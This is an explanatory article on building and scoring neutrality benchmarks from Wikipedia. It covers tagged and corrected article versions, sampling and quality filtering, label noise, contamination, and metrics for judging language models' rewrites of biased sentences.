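The date of the tagged version also matters. Editors often fix an article but forget to remove the tag, so the latest version may no longer have the problem. When Ferschke and colleagues used the version in which the tag first appeared, the F1 score for disputed neutrality rose from 0.75 to 0.80. Random articles served as the unflawed examples in both cases.

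### The same article before and after a tag

Comparing two versions of one article controls for the subject more tightly than comparing similar articles. This is the design of the dataset that Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper (2021), in *Wiki-Reliability*, built from the full history of English Wikipedia up to September 2020. Their method has four steps:

1. Discard every version that another editor later reverted, since vandals sometimes add or remove tags.
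2. Find the first remaining version of an article that carries a given tag, and label it as having the problem.
3. Go forward to the next version without the tag, and label that one as fixed.
4. Remove the tags, links and references from the text, so that a model cannot read the label off the page.

Of the 41 tags that a group of editors maintains for reliability problems, the dataset uses the ten that apply to whole articles and yielded at least 1,000 pairs each. It contains about 476,000 pairs, but 82% concern articles with no references. Only 5,214 pairs, about 1%, concern neutrality, which is still plenty for a benchmark.

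Wong and colleagues also trained classifiers on general measures, such as the number of references and links, without the text. The best result for any tag was 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The neutrality tag was not among the top three, which ranged from 60% to 62%. By contrast, similar measures achieved 0.986 in separating promotional articles from rated ones. Most of the easy clues disappear when both texts come from the same article. Length hardly differs, though fixed versions still tend to have more references than tagged ones.

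The labels need checking, because Wong and colleagues left a manual evaluation of the data for later, and removing a tag does not always mean that someone fixed the article. Even when someone did fix it, editors may also have added new events, sections and sources, so the two versions can differ in much more than neutrality. The method also leaves out articles that still have their tags, which may contain the hardest disputes. Johnson and colleagues similarly warn that pairing isolates a difference, but the articles that can be paired may not be typical. Articles on serving members of the US Congress, for instance, fall under a stricter policy on living people and get extra scrutiny.

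*Leveraging Wikipedia article evolution for promotional tone detection* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2022) extended the idea with WikiEvolve, a dataset containing seven versions of each article from different points in its history, one with promotional tone and six without. The extra versions reflect ordinary edits, which gives a model a better chance of learning which changes concern promotion. De Kock and Vlachos also adapted gradient reversal to read two versions at once. This training method discourages a model from relying on information that should not affect its answer. The adaptation improved the accuracy of four types of model, both on Wikipedia and on text from elsewhere.

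Anyone who scores a model on all seven versions has to allow for their proportions, because a program that always answered "not promotional" would be right 86% of the time. They should also keep all versions of an article together in either the training set or the test set, as Wong and colleagues did with their pairs. Otherwise a model may recognise a test article that it saw with a label during training.

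Wiki-Reliability's data ends in 2020, but newer tags are becoming easier to collect. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a data feed that lists certain maintenance tags with each new version of an article.

### Matching different articles

When a flagged article has no corrected version, or the test maker wants highly rated articles as the neutral examples, the test maker can choose different articles on similar subjects. Bertsch and Bethard (2021), in *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia*, compared three ways of choosing comparison sentences. They began with 284 sentences that editors had tagged as puffery, or praise without verifiable support, such as "renowned journalist". For each one they found an untagged sentence in three places: the same article, a random article, and an article returned by a search for the puffery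 sentence. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each set and looked at which words it relied on.

| Source of untagged sentences | F1 | Some of the most influential words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same article | 0.542 | most, dr, very, famous |
| Random article | 0.780 | school, training, diving, film |
| Article found by search | 0.658 | great, successful, many, impressive |

Taking neutral sentences from random articles gave the highest score but made the worst test, because the classifier mainly learned that editors tag articles about education, film and business. Taking them from the same article as the tagged sentence removed that clue but introduced wrong labels. Many of the supposedly neutral sentences contained phrases like "widely acclaimed", since an article with one tagged sentence often has others that nobody has tagged. Bertsch and Bethard chose the search method, which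 gave the most sensible list of words. Its F1 of 0.658 is slightly below the 0.667 that flagging every sentence would score on a set that is half puffery, so the word list supports their choice better than the score does.

Bertsch and Bethard then tried RoBERTa, a small language model, on the same data. It scored 0.726 from the words alone and 0.963 when they marked each citation's position. Wikipedia allows praise that a reliable source supports, so a citation is a relevant clue. But the model has no access to the source's contents, and they acknowledge that an irrelevant citation could probably make it misclassify a sentence. The test set also had only 57 sentences.

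When a test set compares highly rated articles with others, the two groups also need to be matched for length. The simplest way is to take an excerpt of the same number of words from every article. However, an excerpt from a tagged article may not include the problem that was tagged, and no excerpt can show whether the whole article gives each view its due weight.

A more general remedy is stratification, which means dividing the articles by subject and taking equal numbers of rated and tagged ones from each group. In the invented example, only 50 rated articles are about companies, so the test maker can use only 50 of the 600 tagged ones. On other subjects, the test maker can use all 400 tagged articles and 400 of the 950 rated ones. Guessing from the topic now scores 50%, but the test set has shrunk from 2,000 articles to 900. The groups are also still coarse, so a model can keep guessing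 from the subject if, for example, the rated articles on companies are mostly about old railways and the tagged ones about software startups.

Stratification also discards some real information. *It's All Relative* (2023) scored Wikipedia articles for bias and found generally higher scores in sex, sexuality and gender identity than in science, biology and health. Articles on contested subjects may well be more biased on average, and a tool that helps editors decide what to check could reasonably use that. But a benchmark should not reward a model for using it, because marking an article down for its subject doesn't assess how the article treats that subject. Reporting a separate score for each subject shows whether a model is doing this.

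### Four meanings of "balanced"

Descriptions of these datasets often call them balanced, and the word can mean four different things.

| What is balanced | How the test maker does it | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Include as many neutral texts as non-neutral ones | One group may be mostly about companies |
| Topics | Give both groups the same mix of subjects | One political camp's articles may carry most of the tags |
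| Political sides | Include as many articles about one camp as about the other | Each article may still be slanted |
| Views | Check that each article gives views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources | The selection of sources may be poor |

The invented test set has perfectly balanced labels but badly unbalanced topics. Wong and colleagues balanced both by pairing versions of the same article, but this doesn't ensure that the set covers political camps equally. Wikipedia's term "due weight" refers only to balance among views. No way of sampling articles can produce that balance, so someone has to compare the text with its sources.

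Political balance is the easiest kind to confuse with neutrality. A test maker may reasonably choose 100 articles on politicians from each of two parties, so that a model cannot score higher by favouring one party. But the test maker should not expect the articles to be equally favourable to both parties, because reliable sources may report a scandal about one politician and not another.

### Rated articles as a standard for model-written text

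The datasets so far test whether a model or classifier can recognise a problem in text that people wrote. A rated article could also serve as the standard for an article that a model writes on the same subject. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, reviewed the benchmarks for Wikipedia's core policies and recommended making more use of the articles that editors rate most highly, since these are the most likely to fully meet the neutrality policy.

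The closest existing design in Johnson, Kaffee and Redi's review is FreshWiki, a set of high-quality English articles. Editors wrote most of the text after a cut-off date, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised it. The model writes an article on a given topic, and part of the score measures how faithful the text is to the sources it cites. The reviewers therefore list FreshWiki as a test of verifiability. The nearest benchmark they name for due weight tests how models summarise sources that contradict each other. They list none for judging whether an existing article represents its subject fairly.

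Applying a classifier trained on tagged articles to a model's output takes less work, but Johnson and colleagues advise against using such classifiers outside Wikipedia without further evaluation. A classifier may label any departure from Wikipedia's encyclopedic style as bias. A simple way to check for this is to run it on textbook passages that experts consider fair. If it flags many of them, a chatbot's low score may only mean that the chatbot doesn't write like Wikipedia.

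## What filtering by editorial quality gains and loses

Someone building a neutrality test can use almost everything in Wikipedia's edit history or keep only what passes a check of editorial quality. For sentence pairs, a person may confirm that the editor corrected a bias. For articles, the check is usually Good or Featured status. Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also shrinks the dataset and changes its mix of subjects, lengths, dates and difficulty.

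### Label errors and the size of the set

Zhong and colleagues took sentence pairs from a single collection of revisions and had 4,099 labelled by hand. A program labelled the other 210,888 by treating every sentence before a neutrality edit as biased. This method gave the right label to 87% of the sentences in the hand-labelled pairs. They then trained classifiers on each set and tested them all on the same 2,104 hand-labelled sentences.

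| Training data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,028 hand-labelled sentences | 70.2% | 38.6% | 68.1% |
| 421,776 automatically labelled sentences | 63.6% | 67.1% | 71.8% |
| The automatic set first, then the hand-labelled one | 68.0% | 63.9% | 73.0% |
| The automatic set without the 10% of "biased" sentences that looked least biased | 62.0% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

The large, noisy set produced a better classifier than the small, clean one, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the small set containing too few kinds of bias. Training on both sets worked best. None of the results is impressive, since a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right 59.5% of the time.

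This is a result about training data, and it doesn't carry over directly to tests. A model in training can learn the general pattern despite scattered errors, but in a test every wrong label penalises a model that gave the right answer. If a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random and a model's true accuracy is *a*, its expected score is:

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 13% of labels wrong, a model that is really 90% accurate scores 79.6%, and one that is really 80% accurate scores 72.2%. The models still rank in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.4, so detecting it equally reliably takes about 1.8 times as many test sentences (1 / 0.74²). Automatic labels cost almost nothing, so a large noisy set can easily be better than a small clean one if the aim is only to rank models.

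That holds only if the errors are random, and many are not. For example, some editors cite neutrality when they are fixing clumsy grammar. A model that mistakes clumsiness for bias will gain undeserved points on all of those pairs. Collecting more pairs will not remove this advantage, but checking them by hand will.

Ashkinaze and colleagues preferred the raw Wiki Neutrality Corpus to the hand-checked WIKIBIAS for its realism. That is a good reason to use the raw corpus's mix of sentences but a weaker reason to use its labels. A tool on Wikipedia would encounter sentences that an editor changed for reasons unrelated to neutrality, and it should leave them alone, but the raw corpus counts that as a mistake. A benchmark builder can get both a realistic mix of sentences and hand-checked labels by drawing a random sample of raw edits and having people correct the labels without discarding any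 sentences. WIKIBIAS comes close to this, since its annotators kept the pairs they rejected and relabelled them as neutral.

### What a filter leaves

According to Wikipedia's good articles page, English Wikipedia had 44,349 Good and 6,956 Featured articles out of 7,206,091 in mid-2026. That is 0.71%, or about 1 in 140. More than 51,000 articles is plenty for a benchmark, but the number falls quickly when the builder divides them by subject. At the average rate, a subject with 700 articles would have only five that are Good or Featured.

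Articles on novels show how uneven the remainder can be. Groups of editors called WikiProjects rate the articles in their field for quality and for importance to the field. The table uses an undated count from *WikiProject Novels/Assessment* and leaves out lists, as well as articles with no importance rating.

| Importance | Articles | Good or Featured | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 159 | 14 | 8.8% |
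| High | 1,129 | 55 | 4.9% |
| Mid | 9,423 | 155 | 1.6% |
| Low | 24,098 | 189 | 0.8% |

An article on a major novel is about eleven times as likely to pass the filter as one on a minor novel. Across English Wikipedia, about 9% of top-importance articles rank above B, a range that includes Good and Featured, compared with 0.5% of low-importance articles, according to Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team. A filtered test therefore over-represents well-known subjects, where models have the most background knowledge and many editors have already removed the slant. It includes far fewer articles on small companies and local politicians, which probably attract more promotion and less scrutiny.

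Including the middle ranks would add many more articles, but those ranks are weak evidence of neutrality. Wikipedia's grading scheme describes its ratings as measuring how much work an article needs to reach the next level, which depends on the writing and the depth of coverage. A two-paragraph article can therefore be neutral and still get the lowest rating. The scheme also calls the differences between the three lowest ranks "fairly subjective".

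Filtering by rank also favors longer texts. The mean length of an English Wikipedia article was about 717 words in March 2026, according to Wikipedia. Good articles are usually longer. The short articles that the filter removes are closer in length to a chatbot's answer.

Selecting highly rated articles leaves few about recent events, because these articles tend to be on subjects that editors have had time to work on. For sentence pairs, keeping only recent edits may improve the labels, because the oldest corrections were made while Wikipedia's rules were still developing. Johnson and colleagues cite research indicating that the policies have stabilised in recent years.

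Filtering also tends to make a test easier, partly because the rating criteria require stability, which excludes articles in an edit war. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a benchmark that compares the work of AI research agents with Good articles, marks the stability criterion as not applicable to offline evaluation. That makes sense when scoring a finished text, but Good articles had to meet the criterion, so it has already limited which subjects are in the benchmark.

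Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how often models classified each sentence-level edit correctly across all their prompts. Most edits were either easy or hard. The easy biased sentences generally contained a glaring word, such as "brilliant", which the hard ones lacked. A reviewer who keeps only sentences with obvious bias will therefore keep mostly easy ones, and every model's score will rise. However, the hard group probably also contains most of the wrong labels. To separate mislabeled sentences from subtly biased ones, a reviewer has to read each sentence in its article, which is the laborious part of curation.

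### How quality filters choose training text

The companies that train language models also filter by quality, usually with a program. They start with text from billions of web pages, much of it spam or badly formatted. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the common method:

1. Choose a small set of trusted text. For its PaLM model, Google used Wikipedia and books.
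2. Train a classifier to tell the trusted text from ordinary web pages.
3. Use it to score every web page by how likely it is to belong to the trusted set.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%, and train the language model on those.

An ideal classifier would give a page *x* this score:

score(*x*) = *p*(trusted) / (*p*(trusted) + *p*(web))

Here *p*(trusted) and *p*(web) are how common such a page is in the trusted set and on the web. If plain explanatory prose makes up 10% of both, its score is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If prose with dense citations makes up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web, its score is 0.02 / 0.021 = 0.95. The citation-heavy pages rank far higher, although the trusted set contains five times as much plain prose. The method selects whatever distinguishes the trusted text from the web, which may have little to do with what makes that text good.

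Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on school science questions. But with most of the trusted sets they tried, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the trusted text itself. They attribute this to the scoring rule, which does more to remove pages that look like the bad part of the web than to find pages that look like the trusted set. They conclude that the "quality" these filters measure is close to similarity of style or subject.

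Newer filters often replace the trusted set with a language model's ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a large model rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to imitate its ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such classifiers respond to content or to style. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions.

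The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, depending on the classifier, and it rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers checked with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Between 5% and a little over 7% of the rewritten pages had scored 2 or lower before rewriting and passed the usual threshold of 3 afterward. Some of the rewrites may have been clearer than the originals, and so more educational. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies. They asked students to rate 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below the large model's, so part of the problem is in the ratings used to train the classifiers.

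Earlier research found that these filters also affect whose writing a model learns from. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like the one used for OpenAI's GPT-3 to articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a related risk that filters trained on sources such as Wikipedia may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

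*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) cites Longpre and colleagues (2023) as evidence that removing low-quality text can improve a model even though it leaves less text to train on. But Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on the filtered text were more likely to produce toxic language. A filter can therefore improve a model's general abilities while worsening behaviour that the filter doesn't measure. Neutrality could be affected in the same way, so a developer who filters for quality should test for neutrality separately.

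### Why a good training filter can spoil a test

A filter for training data works if it leads to a better model. It can discard many good pages without much harm, because the web has more. But a benchmark has to include cases that models get wrong, and a quality filter often removes them.

Quality and neutrality are separate properties, so a text can have either one without the other:

| | Neutral | Slanted |
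| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished | A Featured article on a volcano | A well-written company profile that leaves out the lawsuits |
| Clumsy | A short, badly organised article on a village | A fan's tribute to a singer |

A test that compares highly rated articles with flagged ones mostly uses polished neutral texts and clumsy slanted ones, so a model can do well by judging polish. Clumsy neutral texts and polished slanted ones would expose this, but a quality filter removes the badly organised neutral article on the village, and the polished, slanted company profile may never get a tag. Choosing the neutral examples with a filter meant for selecting training data would make the problem worse. If a Wikipedia-like style is enough to raise a page's score, the filter could accept the company profile as an example of neutral writing.

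A benchmark builder can add the missing kinds of text, for example by improving the grammar and organisation of slanted passages without removing the slant, and by making some neutral passages clumsier. A model that can judge neutrality should give nearly the same verdict on a passage before and after it is rewritten. People need to check the rewrites, since a change of style can easily add or remove slant.

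Removing vandalism, duplicates, broken sentences and spelling-only edits does a test no harm, because these items have nothing to do with neutrality. But even this sort of cleaning can remove a great deal from small language editions, as Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues found in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* when they applied a filter meant for web pages to all the non-English Wikipedias. As a rule, a test builder should remove items with wrong labels and keep badly written items whose labels are right.

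### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its material appears in the tested model's training data. Almost any test made from Wikipedia is at risk. Kaffee and Johnson (2024) point out in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination* that a model can learn Wikipedia's text from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, even if the developer does not deliberately include Wikipedia.

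Developers may also show a model the same Wikipedia text several times. In *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*, Clayoquot and Bayer give the example of the Common Pile, an open training dataset released in 2025. Wikipedia and its sister projects supplied about 3.1% of the filtered text. The developers considered them among their best sources and repeated their text six times, raising its share of the training mix to 8.6%.

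Filtering a test for quality may select the articles that appear most often in models' training data. English Wikipedia puts a Featured article on its main page every day, and other websites can copy any article freely. A training-data filter that uses Wikipedia as its trusted text is likely to keep those copies.

The effect of memorisation depends on the task. When a benchmark compares a model's article with the Featured article on the same subject, a model that has memorised the original can score well without weighing any sources. Memorisation helps less with recognising bias, because the article contains the sentence but doesn't label it as biased or neutral. But the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and WIKIBIAS are public, so a model could have been trained on their labels too.

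Contamination usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that the models in their study did poorly at recognising bias even though they had trained on Wikipedia. If the models had done well, it would have been hard to tell how much was due to memorisation.

### Fresh edits and editors' decisions

Kaffee and Johnson propose two remedies. One is to use high-quality text that editors wrote after the model's training data ends. The other is to build tests from editors' activities instead of finished articles, such as pointing out contradictions or arguing over whether to delete an article. They describe Wikipedia as a community that builds an encyclopedia "through contestation and consensus", and argue that the community's decisions can supply answers without extra labelling.

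FreshWiki, the set of recent high-quality articles, follows the first proposal. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi say that nothing in its method is specific to English, so researchers could repeat it in other languages. The method depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, but Kaffee and Johnson acknowledge that outsiders cannot be sure of this for closed models. They want developers to publish the date. Even then, the articles will be too old to test later models, so someone has to keep collecting new ones.

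A recent date doesn't guarantee that the text is new, either. An editor who fixes a slanted sentence today may be restoring wording that was in the article for years, and a new article may reuse paragraphs from an old one. The builder should search earlier versions of Wikipedia for both sentences in a pair and drop the pair if either appeared before the cut-off date.

Biased-neutral pairs already follow the second proposal, since they record what an editor decided to change. A model that has memorised the current article may not have seen the older sentence or the editor's reason for changing it. But some of the editing process is in training data too. The Common Pile includes talk pages, where editors discussing an article may quote a disputed sentence and explain what is wrong with it. Editors' decisions are therefore safest as test material when they are recent.

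Filtering by quality makes it harder to use recent text, because other editors have had little time to check it. A correction made yesterday may be reverted within a week, and a new article may wait a long time for a review. One compromise is to collect each month's corrections, wait three months and keep those that other editors have left in place. Every item is then at least three months old when the test appears, so the test works only for models whose training data ends before the corrections were made.

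Another risk with recent edits is that a language model may have written them. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests how well detectors recognise model-written text in typical Wikipedia editing tasks, including making a biased passage more neutral. If an editor used a chatbot to correct a sentence, the answer key contains that chatbot's wording, and related models may score higher because they write in the same way. Pairs from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid this problem but are much more likely to be in the training data. A builder can include pairs from both periods and report the scores separately. A model that does much better on the older pairs may have memorised some of them, or those pairs may just be easier.

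### Comparing models at several filter levels

Nobody can say in advance how strict a filter should be, but a builder can test how much the choice matters. Johnson and colleagues recommend measuring neutrality in several ways and reporting all the results. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar approach to training data. The developers of a German language model trained models on text that had passed progressively stricter filters, and one on text that a filter had rejected. They used 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for each model so that differences in quantity would not affect the comparison.

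The same design works for a test:

1. Keep every item, and record its quality signals, such as whether annotators accepted the label, how long the edit lasted, the article's rating and the date.
2. Decide on the filter levels before scoring any model, and make the rejected items a separate level.
3. Draw the same number of items at each level, with the same mix of subjects.
4. Score every model at every level, and compare the rankings.

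Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well two rankings agree. For each pair of models, it checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In an invented example, four models classify 1,000 items that a filter accepted and 1,000 that it rejected.

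| Model | Accuracy on accepted items | Accuracy on rejected items | Accuracy on all items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| C | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| D | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Model A is best on the accepted items and model B is best overall. Two of the six pairs among the four models change order between the accepted and rejected items (A and B, and C and D), so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Some of this disagreement is chance. With 1,000 items, a gap of 2 or 3 points between two models could easily be luck, and this applies to A's lead on the accepted items and D's lead on the rejected ones. B's 6-point lead on the rejected items is probably real. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives average scores as well as average ranks because ranks can shift when the differences in performance are very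 small.

The rejected items need a closer look before anyone concludes that B is the better model. If their labels were random, every model would score about 50% on them, so B's 66% suggests that the labels contain some real information. B may be better at spotting subtle bias, or it may have memorised the items or learned to flag clumsy writing that editors happened to fix. Reading 100 of the rejected items on which A and B disagree, each in its article, would show which explanation fits best. If the labels are mostly right, the filter was removing hard cases that belong in the main test.

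## Scoring a model's rewrites of biased sentences

Rewriting tests usually compare a model's neutral version of a biased sentence with a Wikipedia editor's correction. A good rewrite removes the bias without changing the meaning or altering the rest of the sentence, and no single score measures all three.

### Exact matches and BLEU

The strictest score is exact match, the share of rewrites identical to the editor's sentence. It is the official measure for the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, according to *G-SPEED* (2023), a study of small editing models. Pryzant and colleagues used it alongside BLEU, which measures shared wording, to test two systems they had trained on one-word corrections.

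| Output | BLEU (0 to 100) | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The biased sentence, unchanged | 91.3 | 0% |
| The sentence without the word most likely to be biased | 92.4 | 38% |
| A system that finds biased words and then edits them | 93.5 | 46% |
| A system that rewrites the sentence in one step | 93.9 | 45% |

Copying the biased sentences unchanged gives a BLEU score of 91.3 because nearly all the words are already right, and the best system scores less than 3 points higher. A high BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for copying the same sentences. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated news writing, includes a small model trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus that scores 93.0 BLEU. Adding a large language model as a fallback lowered BLEU to 92.8 but raised the system's separate measure of bias reduction from 85% to 92%.

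Exact match has the opposite fault of rejecting good rewrites that differ from the editor's. Pryzant and colleagues read 50 rewrites that had failed to match. In 42% of them, the system had made a different change from the editor, and four-fifths of those changes were valid neutralisations. When cases with a faulty reference rewrite are included, about 40% of the 50 were acceptable. If that small sample is typical, the systems succeeded about two-thirds of the time, not the 45% measured by exact match.

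Pryzant and colleagues also compared both scores with crowdworkers' ratings. Exact match had a correlation of 0.52 with ratings of how much bias a rewrite had removed, and BLEU had a correlation of 0.34. Neither correlated above 0.20 with ratings of how well the rewrite kept the meaning. They concluded that neither score can replace human judgement.

### Counting the words a model removes

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the changes instead of the finished sentences. They ignored capital letters, punctuation and common words such as "the", then listed the words that the model removed (*A*) and the words that the editor removed (*B*):

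- precision = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|
- recall = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|
- overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of words both removed, and |*A* ∪ *B*| is the number at least one removed. F1 combines precision and recall as before.

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used … especially because they think out of date." |
| Editor | "Nowadays, this language is rarely used … especially because they think out of date." |
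| GPT-4 | "This language is rarely used … possibly because it is perceived as out of date." |

The editor removed "unfortunately". GPT-4 removed "unfortunately", "especially" and "think" ("they" is too common to count). Recall is 1/1 = 1, precision is 1/3, F1 is 0.5 and overlap is 1/3.

These scores do not count words that the model adds. GPT-4's "possibly" does not affect them, although it turns a stated reason into a guess. A rewrite can therefore get full marks while adding bias. In another case, the original sentence called Mathew Brady a "noted" photographer, and the editor deleted "noted". One of GPT-4's versions also deleted it, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". This version gets 1 on all four scores because it removed exactly the word the editor did, even though it contains more praise than the original.

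SARI is a measure that does count additions. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a study of correcting factual errors, gives the formula:

SARI = (*F*_add + *F*_keep + *P*_del) / 3

*F*_add and *F*_keep are F1 scores for the word sequences that the model added and kept, and *P*_del is the precision of its deletions. SARI would penalise the extra praise for Brady. But it counts only the editor's additions as correct, so a model that writes "stated" where the editor wrote "said" loses points for an equally neutral word.

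### GPT-4's rewrites and the editors'

Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus under four sets of instructions, producing 800 rewrites. Two sets told the model to neutralise the sentence directly. The other two used constitutional AI, in which the model first critiques the sentence and then revises it based on that critique. For each method, one set also asked the model to change as few words as possible.

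Average recall was 0.79 and average precision 0.37. Excluding common words, GPT-4 added or removed a total of 13.9 words per sentence, while the editors added or removed 3.8. These word counts are derived from the study's regression results. The results varied considerably with the instructions.

| Method | Asked to change few words | Recall | Precision | F1 | Overlap | Words removed | Words added |
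| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critique first | No | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| Critique first | Yes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Direct | No | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Direct | Yes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia's editors | – | – | – | – | – | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Recall tends to rise with the number of words removed, so the high recall of the critique-first rewrites comes partly from heavy editing. The request to change few words affected the direct method less, probably because its basic instructions already specified "minimal changes".

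Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that editors neutralise sentences mainly by removing words, while GPT-4 mainly adds them. The averages support this, but most of the difference comes from rewrites in which GPT-4 wrote a critique first and had no limit on changes. Under the most restrictive instructions, GPT-4 removed more words than it added, as the editors did. Even then, it changed 6.2 words per sentence, and fewer than half of its removals matched the editors'.

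Most of the extra changes seem to have left the facts intact. Two members of the team read 48 rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in three, but no invented facts. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and mentions of another side. For example, when rewriting a sentence about which operating systems support a feature, GPT-4 added that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation. An editor would have to read and probably delete such additions. Hedging a plain fact can also break the policy's rule against stating facts as opinions.

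### Which version readers preferred

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had 147 crowdworkers compare rewrites of 44 sentences. After a short training exercise, each person saw ten original sentences, each with the editor's rewrite and one of GPT-4's in random order. They did not know who had written which. All of GPT-4's rewrites came from the instructions to make few changes.

Participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editors' in 70% of cases for the direct method and 69% for the critique-first method. They judged it more fluent in 65% and 57% of cases, respectively. Participants who answered all three training questions correctly preferred GPT-4's versions at least as often, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the preference. In a follow-up, 20 people were also allowed to answer that there was no substantial difference, which they did in 21% of cases. They still preferred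 GPT-4's direct rewrites to the editors' by 56% to 15%, and its critique-first rewrites by 61% to 25%.

Crowdworkers in the earlier study by Pryzant and colleagues favoured the editors' versions, rating them 0.55 points less biased than the originals on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.47 for the better of the two new systems. The questions differed between the two studies, so their results don't give a precise measure of progress.

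The newer result shows what some readers in the United States like, which may differ from what Wikipedia's editors would accept. The study did not recruit editors. The participants judged each sentence without its article or sources, so they could not check whether a stronger or weaker claim was right.

GPT-4 also corrected grammar and style, which the editors often left alone. The editor of the sentence about Java, for instance, left the broken phrase "they think out of date". People may see a smoother sentence as more neutral. However, the critique-first rewrites had a much smaller lead in fluency than the direct ones and almost the same lead in neutrality, which suggests that fluency doesn't fully explain why they seemed more neutral. A researcher could test this by correcting only the grammar in the editors' versions and repeating the comparison.

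### Are the extra changes errors?

Some of GPT-4's departures from the editors' versions look like improvements. In the sentence about the herbal medicine clinic, the editor had strengthened "can treat" to "treats". GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in the other. Both are sensibly more cautious, since nothing in the sentence shows that the treatments work. The second is probably better because it avoids the loaded word "claims".

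The word counts don't capture this difference. "Treat" appears in neither the editor's version, which has "treats", nor GPT-4's, which has "provides services for", so its removal counts as agreement even though the editor made the claim stronger and the model dropped it.

In the wrestling example, GPT-4's critique-first version replaced the wrestling term "gimmick" with "persona", which Ashkinaze and colleagues consider arguably more faithful to the policy than the editor's version. It also removed "awesome" from the description of the wrestler's raps but called them "engaging", which is still praise.

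How heavily a benchmark should penalise extra changes depends on what they cost. Tests of grammar correction usually give precision more weight than recall, because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error, according to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). A general version of F1 lets the test maker choose the weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

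A β below 1 favours precision, a β above 1 favours recall, and a benchmark that reports only F1 weights the two equally. With β = 0.5, GPT-4 scores highest of its four conditions with the direct method and few changes (0.50) and lowest with the critique-first method and no limit (0.34). With β = 2, it scores highest with the critique-first method and few changes (0.65) and lowest with the direct method and few changes (0.62).

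Precision probably deserves more weight on Wikipedia because volunteers have to check each change. There may also be a social reason. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a research roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer and Bri suggest that editors may change each other's writing conservatively to stay on good terms, even when a fuller rewrite would be more neutral. For someone using a chatbot to revise their own draft, extra changes are less of a problem, and recall may matter more.

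### Evidence from newer models

Ashkinaze and colleagues released their study in 2024, although it was not published at a conference until May 2026. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the scoring method is still useful.

*TSM-Bench* tests GPT-4o mini, a smaller and somewhat newer model, on the same kind of sentence pairs. With only an instruction to neutralise the text, the model had a BLEU score, which measures how closely its wording matches the editors', of 0.34 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding an explanation of the policy and five examples raised the score to 0.55. The share of rewrites accepted by a classifier trained to recognise neutral style rose only from 90% to 91%.

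Much newer models still make unnecessary changes when they repair software. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs and had models fix them. Having planted the bugs, the researchers knew the smallest possible repair. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a one-line bug.

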